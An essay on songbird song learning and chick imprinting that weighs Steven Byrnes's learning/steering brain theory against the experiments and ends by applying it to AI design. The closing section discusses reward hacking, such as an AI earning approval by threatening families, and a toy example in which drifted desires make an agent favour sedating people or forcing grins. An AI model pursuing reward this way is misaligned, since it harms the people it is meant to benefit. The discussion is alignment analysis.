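Yazaki-Sugiyama's laboratory has identified cells that might store the memory of a tutor's song. About an hour after a juvenile first hears a tutor, about 15% of one class of NCM neurons respond to that tutor's song and to almost no other sound, not even the bird's own song. Killing the neurons that respond to the tutor disrupts song learning in juveniles but not in adults.

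Bolhuis and colleagues think HVC may hold a memory of the bird's own song instead. They played adult males the tutor's song, their own song or a stranger's. HVC was more active in birds that had copied more of the tutor's song, but only among those that heard their own song (correlation 0.65). Among birds that heard the tutor's song, the correlation was 0.30 and not significant. Leaving out one unusual bird raised it to 0.76, but the researchers had no formal reason to exclude that bird. A good copy also sounds like the original, so it is hard to tell which of the two songs HVC was responding to.

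There is better evidence that HVC takes part in memorising. Cutting one of its auditory inputs before a young bird hears a tutor prevents normal copying, but cutting it afterwards does not. In juveniles, the NCM neurons that respond to the tutor also send fibres to HVC, and these fibres are gone by adulthood. The simplest reading is that both regions contribute, and that the NCM sends HVC information while the bird is learning. This doesn't show where the memory is stored, since a region can be necessary just because information passes through it. Other regions may also be involved. *Representation of Early Sensory Experience in the Adult Auditory Midbrain* (van der Kant, Derégnaucourt and colleagues, 2013) used brain scans and found a selective response to the tutor's song in the midbrain, which was stronger in birds that had copied more.

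Yazaki-Sugiyama also questions whether the tutor's song is the target throughout practice. Brothers copy different parts of their father's song, and birds stop improving at about the same age however accurate their copies are. She suggests that the young bird uses the tutor's song to form a second template, for the song it will sing itself.

### Dopamine and singing errors

Template matching needs a brain signal that differs depending on whether an attempt was better or worse than usual. Dopamine was a likely candidate, because in animals working for food it rises after an unexpectedly good result and falls after an unexpectedly poor one. In songbirds, neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain release dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia devoted to singing.

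In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and others recorded from dopamine neurons in adult zebra finches. While a bird sang, a computer sometimes played a sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. Other experimenters later showed that this dopamine signal can also change song. When they used light to activate the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher.

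*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) found that bursts of noise could attract birds to a place, even though birds change their song to avoid the same kind of noise. A sound can apparently count as an error during song and be attractive at other times, which suggests that the dopamine neurons that signal singing errors were not simply reacting to an unpleasant noise. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the song circuits, and these were the ones that signalled the errors. Many of the others became more active when the noise played.

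These adults already had a finished song, and the mistakes they heard were artificial. Two studies published in March 2025 recorded dopamine in juveniles practising alone. Kasdin and colleagues followed 25 syllables in six males from day 61 to day 100. They measured how close each rendition came to the bird's eventual adult version and compared it with roughly the previous ten. For nearly every syllable, dopamine in Area X rose after a rendition that was closer than usual and fell after one that was further away. Dopamine therefore depended on recent performance as well as the current attempt, as in the template-matching formula above. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to shift towards the variations that had coincided with high dopamine.

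This does not quite show that the dopamine signal reflects a comparison with the tutor's song, because the renditions were compared with the bird's own adult song. If dopamine favoured some arbitrary quality, such as high pitch, reinforcement would still move the song that way, and the renditions with high dopamine would still be closer to the adult version. A smaller analysis helps to rule this out. When a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, the renditions that contained the feature came with more dopamine.

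Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes the other study, by Jiaxuan Qi and colleagues. Their birds also sang alone in soundproof rooms, and dopamine rose whenever the birds practised, however well they sang. It rose further when a bird sang better than was typical for its age. Birds given drugs that blocked either dopamine or acetylcholine, another chemical messenger that can trigger dopamine release, still sang a great deal but improved much less. This is good evidence that juveniles need these signals to learn, but it doesn't show that the rise or fall in dopamine after each syllable guides the bird's changes to its song. Testing that, as Kasdin and colleagues say, will require raising or lowering dopamine after chosen syllables in a young bird.

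The effects of practice seem to appear first where fibres from the pallium meet the basal ganglia. In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) identified the connections that produce rapid changes in a juvenile's song. Other circuits then consolidate these changes over several hours. Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia made the birds learn faster and left a lasting change in their songs.

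### An inherited signal with a learned standard

A zebra finch can inherit a circuit that rewards it for closely matching the song it has memorised, whatever that song is. It could not inherit a reward for singing its own father's song in particular, because each father sings a different one. A zebra finch fostered by Bengalese finches presumably learns its foster father's song with the same dopamine neurons that would otherwise have guided it towards a zebra finch's song.

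The circuit still contributes to learning in several ways. It sends its evaluation of the song to the parts of the brain that control singing, and not to those that control other behaviour, such as where the bird flies. It compares each attempt with recent ones, so the bird keeps getting useful information as it improves. The rise in dopamine during any practice may also help to keep the bird singing. The error signals shrink when a male sings to a female, when he has more to gain from performing than from correcting himself.

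The memory of a song can guide practice only if it is in a form the learning circuit can use. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025), a modelling study, treats this as a reinforcement learning problem in which a learner without outside rewards has to build an internal measure of good performance. Some innate wiring must therefore connect the learned song, or the result of comparing it with the bird's voice, to the dopamine neurons. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (2014) examines one candidate, a pathway to the midbrain from a part of the pallium that resembles the output layer of the mammalian cortex. Nobody yet knows where in the brain the comparison takes place.

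A male that never hears a tutor also practises and ends up with a stable but abnormal song. If Marler was right that such a bird works from a rough innate model, its dopamine should rise when its song comes closer to that model. Dopamine recordings from isolated males could test this.

### What ends the learning

Memorising and practising come to an end in different ways. As with imprinting in chicks, both age and experience matter.

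A young male kept away from adult song can still memorise a song at a later age than usual, but not indefinitely. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, birds that had heard no song by day 60 learned nothing from the same session that worked at day 45, though they might have learned from a longer one. Kudo and colleagues looked for a matching change in the NCM by recording from slices of brain. The proportion of neurons that fired spontaneously rose from 62% at day 20 to about 80% at day 40, then fell back by day 60. Isolation from song altered this pattern, but the recordings cannot show whether the change in firing affects learning.

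Hearing a tutor seems to hasten the end of the critical period. Neurons receive many of their inputs on tiny outgrowths called spines, which come and go while a circuit is changing. In HVC, spines grow larger and more stable during the night after a young bird first hears a tutor. In many isolated birds, they don't become as stable as an adult's until about day 60, so the tutor's song apparently speeds up a change that would happen anyway.

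As the bird learns, inhibition also stops the tutor's song from activating the circuits for singing. In juveniles, the song excites HVC neurons that drive singing, while in adults neighbouring inhibitory neurons suppress this response. Daniela Vallentin, Michael Long and colleagues reported in 2016 that the inhibition increased with how much a bird had learned, regardless of its age. It suppressed responses to syllables the bird had already copied, but not to those it was still learning. This would let a bird protect a finished syllable from further change while it learned the next.

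Practising song helps to end the practice period. Hayase and colleagues prevented young males from singing by hanging a small weight from the neck during the day, which lowered their posture slightly but let them eat, drink and call. The birds lived with their fathers and heard them sing. From about day 30 to day 100, they each produced fewer than 500 bouts of song, less than 1% of the normal number. When the weight was removed, they sang like juveniles, and within four weeks they had crystallised songs. These matched their fathers' songs about as well as the songs of three birds that had kept singing despite the weight.

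The comparison involved only five birds against three, but the result is hard to reconcile with a practice period that simply ends at day 90. The birds' gene activity is also consistent with this result. Singing switches on a set of genes in the brain region that controls the vocal muscles, and this response weakens as the bird practises more. In the released birds, the response was as strong as in juveniles, although other genes whose activity changes with age had reached adult levels.

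Yazaki-Sugiyama takes a different view, that song crystallises at a set age however well the bird has learned it. The two views may be closer than they seem, because an ordinary male of 90 days has sung tens of thousands of times, whether his copy is good or poor, and so has a male raised without a tutor. If the period closes because of how much a bird has practised, rather than how well it has learned, then every bird that sings a normal amount will fix its song at about the same age.

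The birds also memorised their fathers' songs while hardly singing, which seems to contradict Leitão and Gahr. But the weights went on at about day 30, a few days after babbling usually begins, and did not silence the birds completely. If 75 seconds of a tutor's song can be enough to form a memory, a few days of babbling might be enough to make memorisation possible.

Even a fixed song needs maintenance. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that as a zebra finch's song matures, pulses of dopamine shift towards the start of the sequence. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of the sequence in adults, the song slowly deteriorated.

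### Birds that learn new songs every year

A male canary returns to plastic song each autumn and crystallises a song between winter and spring, rather than fixing one for life. He also continues to rely on hearing. Okanoya and Yamaguchi note that an adult canary's song decays after deafening until, within about 13 months, it closely resembles that of a bird deafened when very young. They suspect that continued learning is only part of the reason. Unlike a white-crowned sparrow, which repeats the same song, a canary sings many kinds of phrase in a changing order and may need to hear itself to keep track of them.

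The yearly cycle of canary song continues even without hearing. *Recurrent development of song idiosyncrasy without auditory inputs in the canary* (2018) describes males deafened at about a month old, before they had left the nest. They had no tutor's song to remember and could not hear themselves sing, but their songs became fixed in spring and variable again later on the same schedule as those of hearing birds. In both their first and second years, they sang only about half as many types of syllable as hearing birds.

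## Can a learning part and an innate part of the brain explain imprinting?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a general theory of how inherited circuits guide learning. It divides the brain into a learning part and an innate part. Imprinting is one of his examples, and the chick experiments are detailed enough to test the theory.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

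Byrnes sets out the division in *Two subsystems*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Byrnes says it "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. Its learning rules and the general plan of its wiring are innate, but its connection strengths, or whatever else learning adjusts, start out random.

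The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that holds specific rules, such as which form to attach for which state. In an animal, such rules might produce goosebumps in the cold or fear at the edge of a cliff. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and corrections to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although their cortexes learn in roughly the same way.

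For a chick, this puts the pallium on the learning side and the optic tectum on the steering side. Byrnes thinks each side needs its own way of processing what the animal sees. A dark patch expanding overhead often means a bird of prey is diving, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when they see one. The visual cortex might learn to represent such patches, but the genome could not specify in advance which neurons would do so, so it could not connect them to the circuit for running. It can connect a detector in the superior colliculus, because that detector is itself innate. The cortex can then learn patterns too specific for a detector to have evolved, such as the smell of one tree.

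The theory resembles the "triune brain" of the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution added an emotional brain and then a thinking brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that this older theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. He thinks both of his subsystems are at least as old as the vertebrates, and that humans differ from frogs mostly in how much learning tissue they have. The telencephalon, which is mostly learning tissue in his scheme, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

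### The symbol-grounding problem

If an animal learns everything it knows about the individuals around it, the neurons that represent its mother will differ from one animal to the next, yet innate circuits have to respond to her. Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025). The "symbols" are learned patterns of brain activity, and grounding one means connecting it to the innate reaction it should produce.

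A learning circuit needs a ground-truth signal showing what its output should have been, so it is not enough to say that the animal learns the connection. Some innate circuit has to produce that signal without being able to recognise the mother. Byrnes admits that one possible conclusion is that no solution exists and the brain does not learn from scratch. But an inherited representation of hens would solve only part of the problem, because a chick also has to recognise one particular hen among many.

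His solution is the Thought Assessor, a trained predictor that takes input from the learned world-model and sends the Steering Subsystem a prediction of one specific quantity. The genome determines where the predictor sends its output and which signal trains it, while learning determines what makes it respond. One Thought Assessor might predict goosebumps and another crying. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who supports the theory in Asterisk magazine, says there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

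### The MOMMY circuit

Byrnes wrote his account of imprinting as an exercise in applying the theory. He considers it plausible, but says that he has not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. It concerns a gosling and works as follows:

1. The optic tectum detects something that looks roughly like a mother. Its rules must be crude, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes.
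2. The tectum then sends a ground-truth signal to a Thought Assessor that Byrnes names MOMMY, which receives mainly visual information.
3. The signal indicates that MOMMY's output should be high for whatever the gosling is seeing, and MOMMY's connections change to make it so.
4. After a critical period, which Byrnes places at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the Steering Subsystem stops sending corrections, and MOMMY never changes again.
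5. From then on, MOMMY responds to anything that matches what it learned. The Steering Subsystem uses this response to reward the gosling for being near the object and looking at it, and for planning to get near it.

In the simplest form of this kind of learning, two equations describe the training:

error = ground-truth signal − MOMMY's output

change in a connection = learning rate × error × activity of its input

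Suppose a hen is in view, the signal is 1 and MOMMY's output is 0.2. The error is 0.8, so connections from the neurons that respond to the hen become much stronger. Once the output reaches 0.9, the error is 0.1 and the connections change little. After the critical period, the error is zero whatever the gosling sees.

As in the two-process theory, the innate detector can be crude because learning supplies the details. The genome specifies the connection that carries MOMMY's output, so innate circuits can use that output without access to the learned idea of a mother.

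Byrnes does not say what happens when the tectum detects nothing suitable. If MOMMY only received signals for a high output, it could reduce its error to zero by responding strongly to everything. So it would also need a signal for a low output when the gosling was looking at something else, such as bare ground.

### How well the circuit fits the chick experiments

Byrnes's circuit needs one mechanism for the first, unlearned response and another for learning, and experiments support this. Damage to the IMM prevents chicks from imprinting on a box but leaves much of their attraction to a stuffed hen. Rosa Salva and colleagues add that damage to several other forebrain regions impairs visual learning but has not affected the predisposition. They take this as indirect evidence for a route from the retina to the tectum.

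This evidence supports the two-process theory just as well, and that theory assumes less, because the predisposition only has to affect what the chick looks at and approaches. Byrnes adds a signal that goes directly from the detector to the learning circuit. An experiment that supported this addition would have to show that the detector affects learning even when chicks look at two objects equally.

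The existing results do not show this clearly. Chicks learned the colour of a walking hen made of dots more easily than the colour of less lifelike displays, but this may be because they watched the hen more closely. A stuffed hen should activate a mother detector more strongly than a box does, yet chicks take longer to learn a stuffed hen. If there is a ground-truth signal for imprinting, it probably does not depend on the face preference alone. In a fuller version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes that innate circuits direct attention as well as train the predictors, which makes the two theories more similar.

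A crude detector would explain why chicks accept boxes, especially if movement is enough to activate it. It is harder to explain why Bateson's chicks learned the look of their pens, since a wall has no face and does not move. A detector that accepted walls would exclude almost nothing. If looking at a wall instead produced the signal for a low output, chicks should learn that a wall is not their mother. They may learn about pens in some other way that Byrnes's circuit does not include.

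A single detector is also too simple. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which newborn animals combine many weak, short-lived biases about things like sound, movement and colour to make better choices without learning. Byrnes's circuit could use a combination of such biases as its ground-truth signal. It would not matter that they are short-lived, because the circuit needs the signal only while MOMMY is learning.

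Byrnes's period of 13 to 16 hours is too short, since chicks kept in darkness can imprint during their first three days, but he could easily lengthen it. A hormone such as T3 could also act as the innate control on learning that he has in mind. But imprinting itself raises T3 in the brain and keeps the chick able to learn for longer, so what the chick learns affects the sensitive period. In the MOMMY circuit, by contrast, the Steering Subsystem closes the period regardless of what the gosling has learned.

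### Learning after the period has closed

The permanent freeze conflicts most with the evidence. Chicks that have imprinted on one object can learn a second one several days later, and can come to prefer it if they spend long enough with it. A frozen MOMMY would keep responding to the first object and ignore a second that looked quite different.

Some learning can still happen after the freeze because the rest of the Learning Subsystem keeps changing. For example, a chick's brain might learn that an unfamiliar view belongs to the same hen, and so activate MOMMY without MOMMY itself changing. This would not explain a new attachment to a ball of another colour.

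The chick might also learn from ordinary rewards that the second ball is good company, while MOMMY still responds to the first. This would explain why the original preference can return after a few days alone. However, the IMM's responses to an imprinted object weakened after chicks spent time with other chicks, which suggests that the original memory can change too. But the IMM may not contain the equivalent of MOMMY, since Byrnes expects most such predictors to be in the amygdala, the septum and part of the striatum. A simpler explanation for the new preference is that learning slows after the sensitive period but does not stop.

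### Innate responses in the pallium

In chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a part of the pallium, distinguished faces from other patterns. They should not have done so if the pallium learns from scratch.

A possible reply is that these neurons receive a signal from a face detector elsewhere. Kobylkov and colleagues think the region is probably not an early stage in face detection, and point out that much of its visual input comes through the tectum. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also suggest that the neurons' activity may reflect signals from below the pallium. They argue that a computer could identify the face from that activity very soon after the picture appeared, which would leave little time for processing in the pallium.

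The computer's accuracy rose above chance after only 30 milliseconds. But the experimenters caution that they smoothed the recordings with a filter about 100 milliseconds wide, which may have affected the timing. Smoothing can make activity seem to begin earlier than it did. The reply is still plausible, but this timing is only weak evidence for it.

Some similar evidence comes from people. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe electrical recordings from babies one to four days old, in which part of the response to faces seemed to come from the cortex. Such recordings locate activity only approximately, and these babies had already seen faces.

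Nobody has found the detector that would send the signal. Kobylkov and Vallortigara consider the amygdala a promising candidate, and *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for it. When visually naive chicks saw a stuffed hen, more neurons became active in this part of the amygdala than in a comparison group of chicks. This gives Byrnes only limited support, because he places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. He could answer that the amygdala contains Thought Assessors, and that the activity came from ground-truth signals reaching them. Counting active cells cannot show whether the amygdala detected the hen or received a signal from another region that did.

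Experiments on monkeys raise another difficulty. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from 222 neurons in the superior colliculus of two macaques as the animals viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, food and manufactured objects. The pictures were matched for contrast, size and other simple features. A preference for faces appeared within 50 milliseconds, whereas object-selective responses in the cortex's face regions usually take 80 to 100. The neurons' early activity also distinguished upright faces from inverted ones, but with only 59% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

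This looks like the fast, crude detector that Byrnes needs, but the colliculus seems to have depended on signals from the visual cortex rather than on its direct input from the eye. When the researchers temporarily silenced the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, nearly all visual responses in the colliculus disappeared, including the preference for faces.

Silencing the relay removed responses to every kind of picture, so the cortex need not have detected the faces. In a computer model, Yu and colleagues found that simple filters like those in the first visual area of the cortex provide enough information to identify faces about 80% of the time, and the colliculus could do the remaining processing. But Byrnes argues that the genome cannot connect an innate detector to cortical neurons whose roles depend on learning, and this arrangement would require something similar. The experiment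 used adults, so the colliculus may work differently at birth, and the evidence from chicks suggests a more direct route in birds. Byrnes is not certain that the innate visual detectors are in the colliculus, and suggests that some may be in a neighbouring part of the brainstem.

### Song as a test of the theory

Song learning provides better evidence for a ground-truth signal than imprinting does. In young zebra finches, a live tutor's singing triggers dopamine release in HVC, and the birds need this dopamine to copy his song. The dopamine seems to signal when to learn without specifying the song, much as Byrnes imagines the tectum signaling when a mother is in view.

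Marblestone also uses Byrnes's theory to interpret song practice. He suggests that the bird's brain first builds something like a Thought Assessor to judge how closely its song matches the tutor's, then uses these judgments to train its singing. Marblestone is a little too confident in saying that dopamine tracks how close each note is to the tutor's song, since the experiments with practising juveniles mostly compared each attempt with the bird's own adult song.

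The innate part of the song template is the difficulty for Byrnes. In zebra finches raised without a tutor, neurons in the auditory part of the pallium already respond best to silent gaps of the length found in zebra finch song. If these neurons are part of the template, the pallium contains inherited information about the species' song. It seems unlikely that the neurons learned the gaps from the bird's own voice, because birds raised without a tutor sing with gaps that are too long.

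As with faces, the tuning could come from lower in the brain, or from a simple inherited property of the neurons, such as how quickly they recover after a sound. Byrnes allows for innate settings of this kind, and a preferred length of silence is much simpler than an arrangement of eyes and beak. Recordings from the auditory midbrain of isolated birds could show whether the tuning is already present there.

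### Does so much mixing make the division artificial?

A critic could argue that the brain does not have a learning part and an innate part, because both kinds of process occur throughout it. The pallium of naive animals responds selectively to faces and to the rhythm of song, while the midbrain, which should be mostly fixed, responds selectively to the song a zebra finch learned from its tutor. Kobylkov and Vallortigara make a more general argument about the newborn brain. They call the blank-slate view oversimplified and say that neuroscientists now largely accept that brain networks have some organisation at birth.

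Byrnes's theory allows the two parts to interact, however. The Steering Subsystem can train the Learning Subsystem only by sending it signals, so some innate responses should appear in the pallium. The two parts would still differ even if the brainstem learned a little. Marblestone accepts that the steering regions can change throughout life, but says that they change far less than the cortex does. He also cites a 2023 survey that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many specialised circuits there, although the number of cell types does not show what the circuits do.

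The reply is reasonable, but it could protect the theory from almost any result. A defender can attribute an innate response in the pallium to a signal from lower brain regions, to learning inside the egg or to a bias in how the pallium learns, and can dismiss learning in the midbrain as a minor adjustment. The theory is easier to test if it predicts that the pallium does not create categories as specific as upright faces on its own. If neurons in a naive chick's tectum and amygdala responded equally to upright and inverted faces, while neurons in its pallium distinguished them, the pallium would be doing innate work that Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem. Without recordings that compare these regions, the evidence that one mechanism guides the learning of another is much better than the evidence for how Byrnes divides the two.

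### Artificial agents that imprint

Other researchers doubt that learning needs much specialised help. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University trains artificial agents in digital copies of the screen-walled chambers where it raises chicks. If an agent with only general learning mechanisms imprinted as chicks do, there would be less reason to believe in an innate mother detector.

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021), the agents had simulated bodies like those of young birds and saw their surroundings through a camera. They had no built-in interest in other agents. One neural network learned to predict what the agent would see after each action, and another chose actions to maximise a reward:

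reward = prediction error − cost of moving

The agents were therefore curious, in that they gained more reward from sights they could not yet predict. Ten of them trained together in a plain white room for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then turned learning off and divided each agent's average distance from its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. The ratio was 0.22, so the agents stayed close together. In a more natural setting with grass and trees, agents raised together scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 and did not group.

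Another experiment more closely resembled imprinting. Each agent grew up alone with one object that moved unpredictably, then chose between that object and another of a different colour or shape. The agents spent more than half their time near the familiar object in both the colour and shape tests, whichever object they had trained with.

The agents came to prefer a familiar object because they were rewarded for seeking the unfamiliar. During training, the moving object was the hardest thing in the room to predict, so the agents learned to approach it, and they kept doing so after learning had stopped. Lee and colleagues say that the agents would have gone on seeking unpredictable experiences if learning had stayed on. The agents therefore needed both a sensitive period, which the experimenters imposed, and an environment in which the right object was the least predictable thing, which a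 farmyard would not guarantee.

Chicks do not seem to imprint in quite this way. They can switch from preferring a new colour to preferring the familiar one within an hour, while they can still learn, and they also learn what motionless walls look like. Curiosity and a well-timed freeze can produce something like imprinting in the agents, but this does not show that chicks use them.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared agents and chicks more directly. Each chick had spent a week with one virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. The researchers trained 312 agents in copies of the same chambers, using three methods of rewarding novelty. They then turned learning off to imitate the end of the critical period. Chicks and agents could choose between a screen showing the familiar object and a blank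 screen opposite.

| Group | Number tested | Average time near the familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks | 23 | 88% |
| Agents rewarded for failing to predict the next view | 104 | 67% |
| Agents rewarded for failing to predict a random network's response to the view | 104 | 59% |
| Agents rewarded for views unlike earlier ones | 104 | 50% |

Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. The agents differed greatly from one another, although they all had the same type of network and were raised in equally simple surroundings.

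A harder test measured whether the chicks and agents could recognise the object from new angles. One screen showed the familiar object from any of 12 ranges of view, 11 of them new. The other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the angle used in training, so on most trials the unfamiliar object looked more like what the chick or agent had seen before. Even so, 87% of the chicks reliably recognised the familiar object. Only 5% of the agents did, and 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar one.

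The chicks' consistency suggests that something innate limits what they can learn to prefer, but it could be a mother detector, a better learning rule or the design of the chick's body. The agents' poor results are also weak evidence about what general learning can achieve, because their visual networks had only two layers. Pak and colleagues suspect that memory and decision-making are more of a problem than vision, since similar visual networks had learned to recognise objects from new angles in earlier work. Giving the same agents a crude detector and a reward like Byrnes's would test whether more of them would imprint.

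The laboratory's position leaves room for innate help with learning. In Brain Inspired's *BI 173 Justin Wood* (2023), Wood said that artificial agents might need different bodies, as well as different brains, to close the gap with animals. In a more recent talk, Samantha Wood, a member of the same team, argued that newborn abilities can emerge from general-purpose networks in specialised bodies. This view leaves much less for an innate circuit such as Byrnes's to do, but it still relies on inherited structure, most of it outside the brain.

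### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

The same laboratory tested whether experience can overturn one of the chick's earliest expectations. Chicks search for an object that has moved out of sight, as if it still existed. They might learn this by watching objects disappear and reappear, or they might have the expectation before they ever see that happen. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks for four days with a single virtual object that never went behind anything. In the tests, the object moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near that screen than near the other one.

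In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object, hid it, and carried it away. Seven of the eight chicks still favoured the correct screen. Each chick had more than 700 tests, so the results for individual birds are fairly reliable.

The researchers then raised eight more chicks, four in each of two worlds. In one, an object that went behind a screen always reappeared from behind the same screen. In the other, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. The worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events over four days. In the tests, the screens never came down to reveal the object.

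All four chicks from the teleporting world spent more of the first minute near the screen where the object had disappeared, as did the four from the normal world. A chick that had learned the teleporting world's rule should have gone to the opposite screen. With only four chicks in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of upbringing, but it is still good evidence that thousands of contrary examples did not reverse the chicks' behaviour.

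Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation develops in the egg. Before a chick can see, waves of activity cross its retina as connected patches that move continuously, somewhat like moving objects. A learning rule that links events close together in time could use these waves to prepare the brain for lasting objects before the chick has seen any, and an early critical period might then protect what the brain had learned.

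Byrnes offers another explanation in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, which he describes as a quick and poorly researched post. He suggests that the tectum keeps a map of the places around the chick where there may be something worth approaching. New visual information updates the map, and when part of the scene moves, that part of the map moves with it. If an object goes behind a screen, the map still marks that place for a while. If the screen then moves, the mark moves too, which would explain the harder test. The map works only because real objects do not teleport. But the chick need not have learned this, and seeing objects teleport would not change the map's workings.

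Byrnes calls the idea a hunch and does not know whether the tectum can move its map in this way. He points out that rats without a cortex can still find their way around fairly well and swim to a platform they can see. This shows that the lower brain can guide quite complex movement, but not that it can keep track of a hidden object.

Another of the laboratory's findings is harder for Byrnes to explain. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place are later worse at finding hidden objects. If the tectum's map does not depend on learning, seeing the jumps should not damage it. The jumps might instead have made it harder for the chicks to learn what the object looked like, since chicks need to see smooth movement to develop normal object recognition. A chick that did not recognise the object would have less reason to search for it.

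Testing chicks with damage to the pallium could help distinguish the two explanations. If Byrnes is right, these chicks should still go to the correct screen, as long as they want to reach what is behind it. A stuffed hen would be a better object to hide than a box, because chicks do not need to imprint on a hen to approach it.

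## Giving an artificial agent a drive aimed at a learned concept

Byrnes developed his account of goslings with artificial agents in mind. A programmer who wants an AI to care about people has the same symbol-grounding problem as the gosling's genome, because the AI will learn its own concept of a person. But the programmer can write a face detector, just as the genome can build a crude mother detector.

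Imprinting suggests a design with three parts. A simple built-in detector labels examples, for instance by sending a signal whenever a face is in view. A predictor learns which patterns in the agent's world-model go with that signal. The agent's reward then depends on the predictor, which can respond to a person who is out of sight or only imagined. The MOMMY circuit works this way, and Byrnes applies the same design to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He proposes that innate responses to faces, voices and gait feed a "thinking of a conspecific" flag in the Steering Subsystem.

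Byrnes is planning for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would learn from rewards in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. The bird experiments provide evidence about how detectors and learning can work together, but the case for using this design in an AI rests almost entirely on argument.

### Targets that are too wide or too narrow

A chick attaches itself to a box because its detector is too wide, an error that seldom matters in nature. A detector that accepted only the front view of a hen would be too narrow, and a chick that hatched behind its mother might not imprint on her. The predictor can also be too wide and respond to every hen in the yard, or too narrow and stop responding to the chick's own mother when she turns round.

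In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes the same two errors in an AI's "moral circle", the set of beings it would care about. An AI with too narrow a circle might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, while one with too wide a circle might spend resources that could have gone to people on the welfare of teddy bears. Human instincts also leave plenty of room for disagreement. Some people care about the feelings of flies, and someone who thinks of bees as automatons may change their mind after reading about them. Byrnes adds that people sometimes shut out another person's suffering because sympathy is unpleasant, so a narrow circle doesn't always come from failing to recognise someone.

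For an AI, Byrnes would replace the innate detectors with ordinary machine-learning classifiers for faces and speech. He is inclined to tune them to people and not to animals, reasoning that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. That is weak protection for animals, because treating them well often requires some sacrifice. Better classifiers would correct only the labels, and even perfect labels for human faces would not determine how the predictor should respond to a being without a face.

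### When the labels continue and when they stop

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes "sculpting", the process that shapes an agent's desires, from learning about the world, which updates its beliefs. Sculpting happens when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and so gains a desire to do it. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala is an example of learning about the world. An AI has to keep updating its beliefs to be of much use, but a programmer could stop some or all of the updates to its desires.

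One reason to stop the rewards is that the longer they shape an agent's desires, the more closely those desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, an agent might learn to get approval by threatening people's families. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and Byrnes calls its cause over-sculpting.

Stopping the updates too early, or under-sculpting, causes a different problem. The desires that people want an AI to have involve loose concepts such as helpfulness or human flourishing, and the associations that make up each concept change as the AI learns. A desire attached to such a concept may come to favour something nobody intended, even though the desire itself has not been updated.

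By 2026 Byrnes was calling this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction here is the output of a Thought Assessor, such as the snap judgement that something is good or honest. If labels keep training the reaction, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmer meant. If the labels stop, the earlier training gradually loses its meaning as the AI's understanding changes.

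A small example shows both problems. Suppose the predictor has two inputs from the world-model, one for how well a person is doing and one for how broadly the person is smiling:

output = (*w*₁ × wellbeing) + (*w*₂ × smile)

The built-in detector responds only to smiles, so its label always equals the smile input. At first the agent meets only people who are well and smiling, so both inputs are 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of its input. If both weights start at zero, they rise together until each is 0.5 and the output matches the label.

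The agent can now choose to help a person, force them into an unnaturally broad grin, or sedate them, which leaves a faint smile.

| Action | Wellbeing | Smile | Calm | Output after early training | Output if labels continue | Output if labels stop and the first input shifts to calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Force a grin | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
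| Sedate | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

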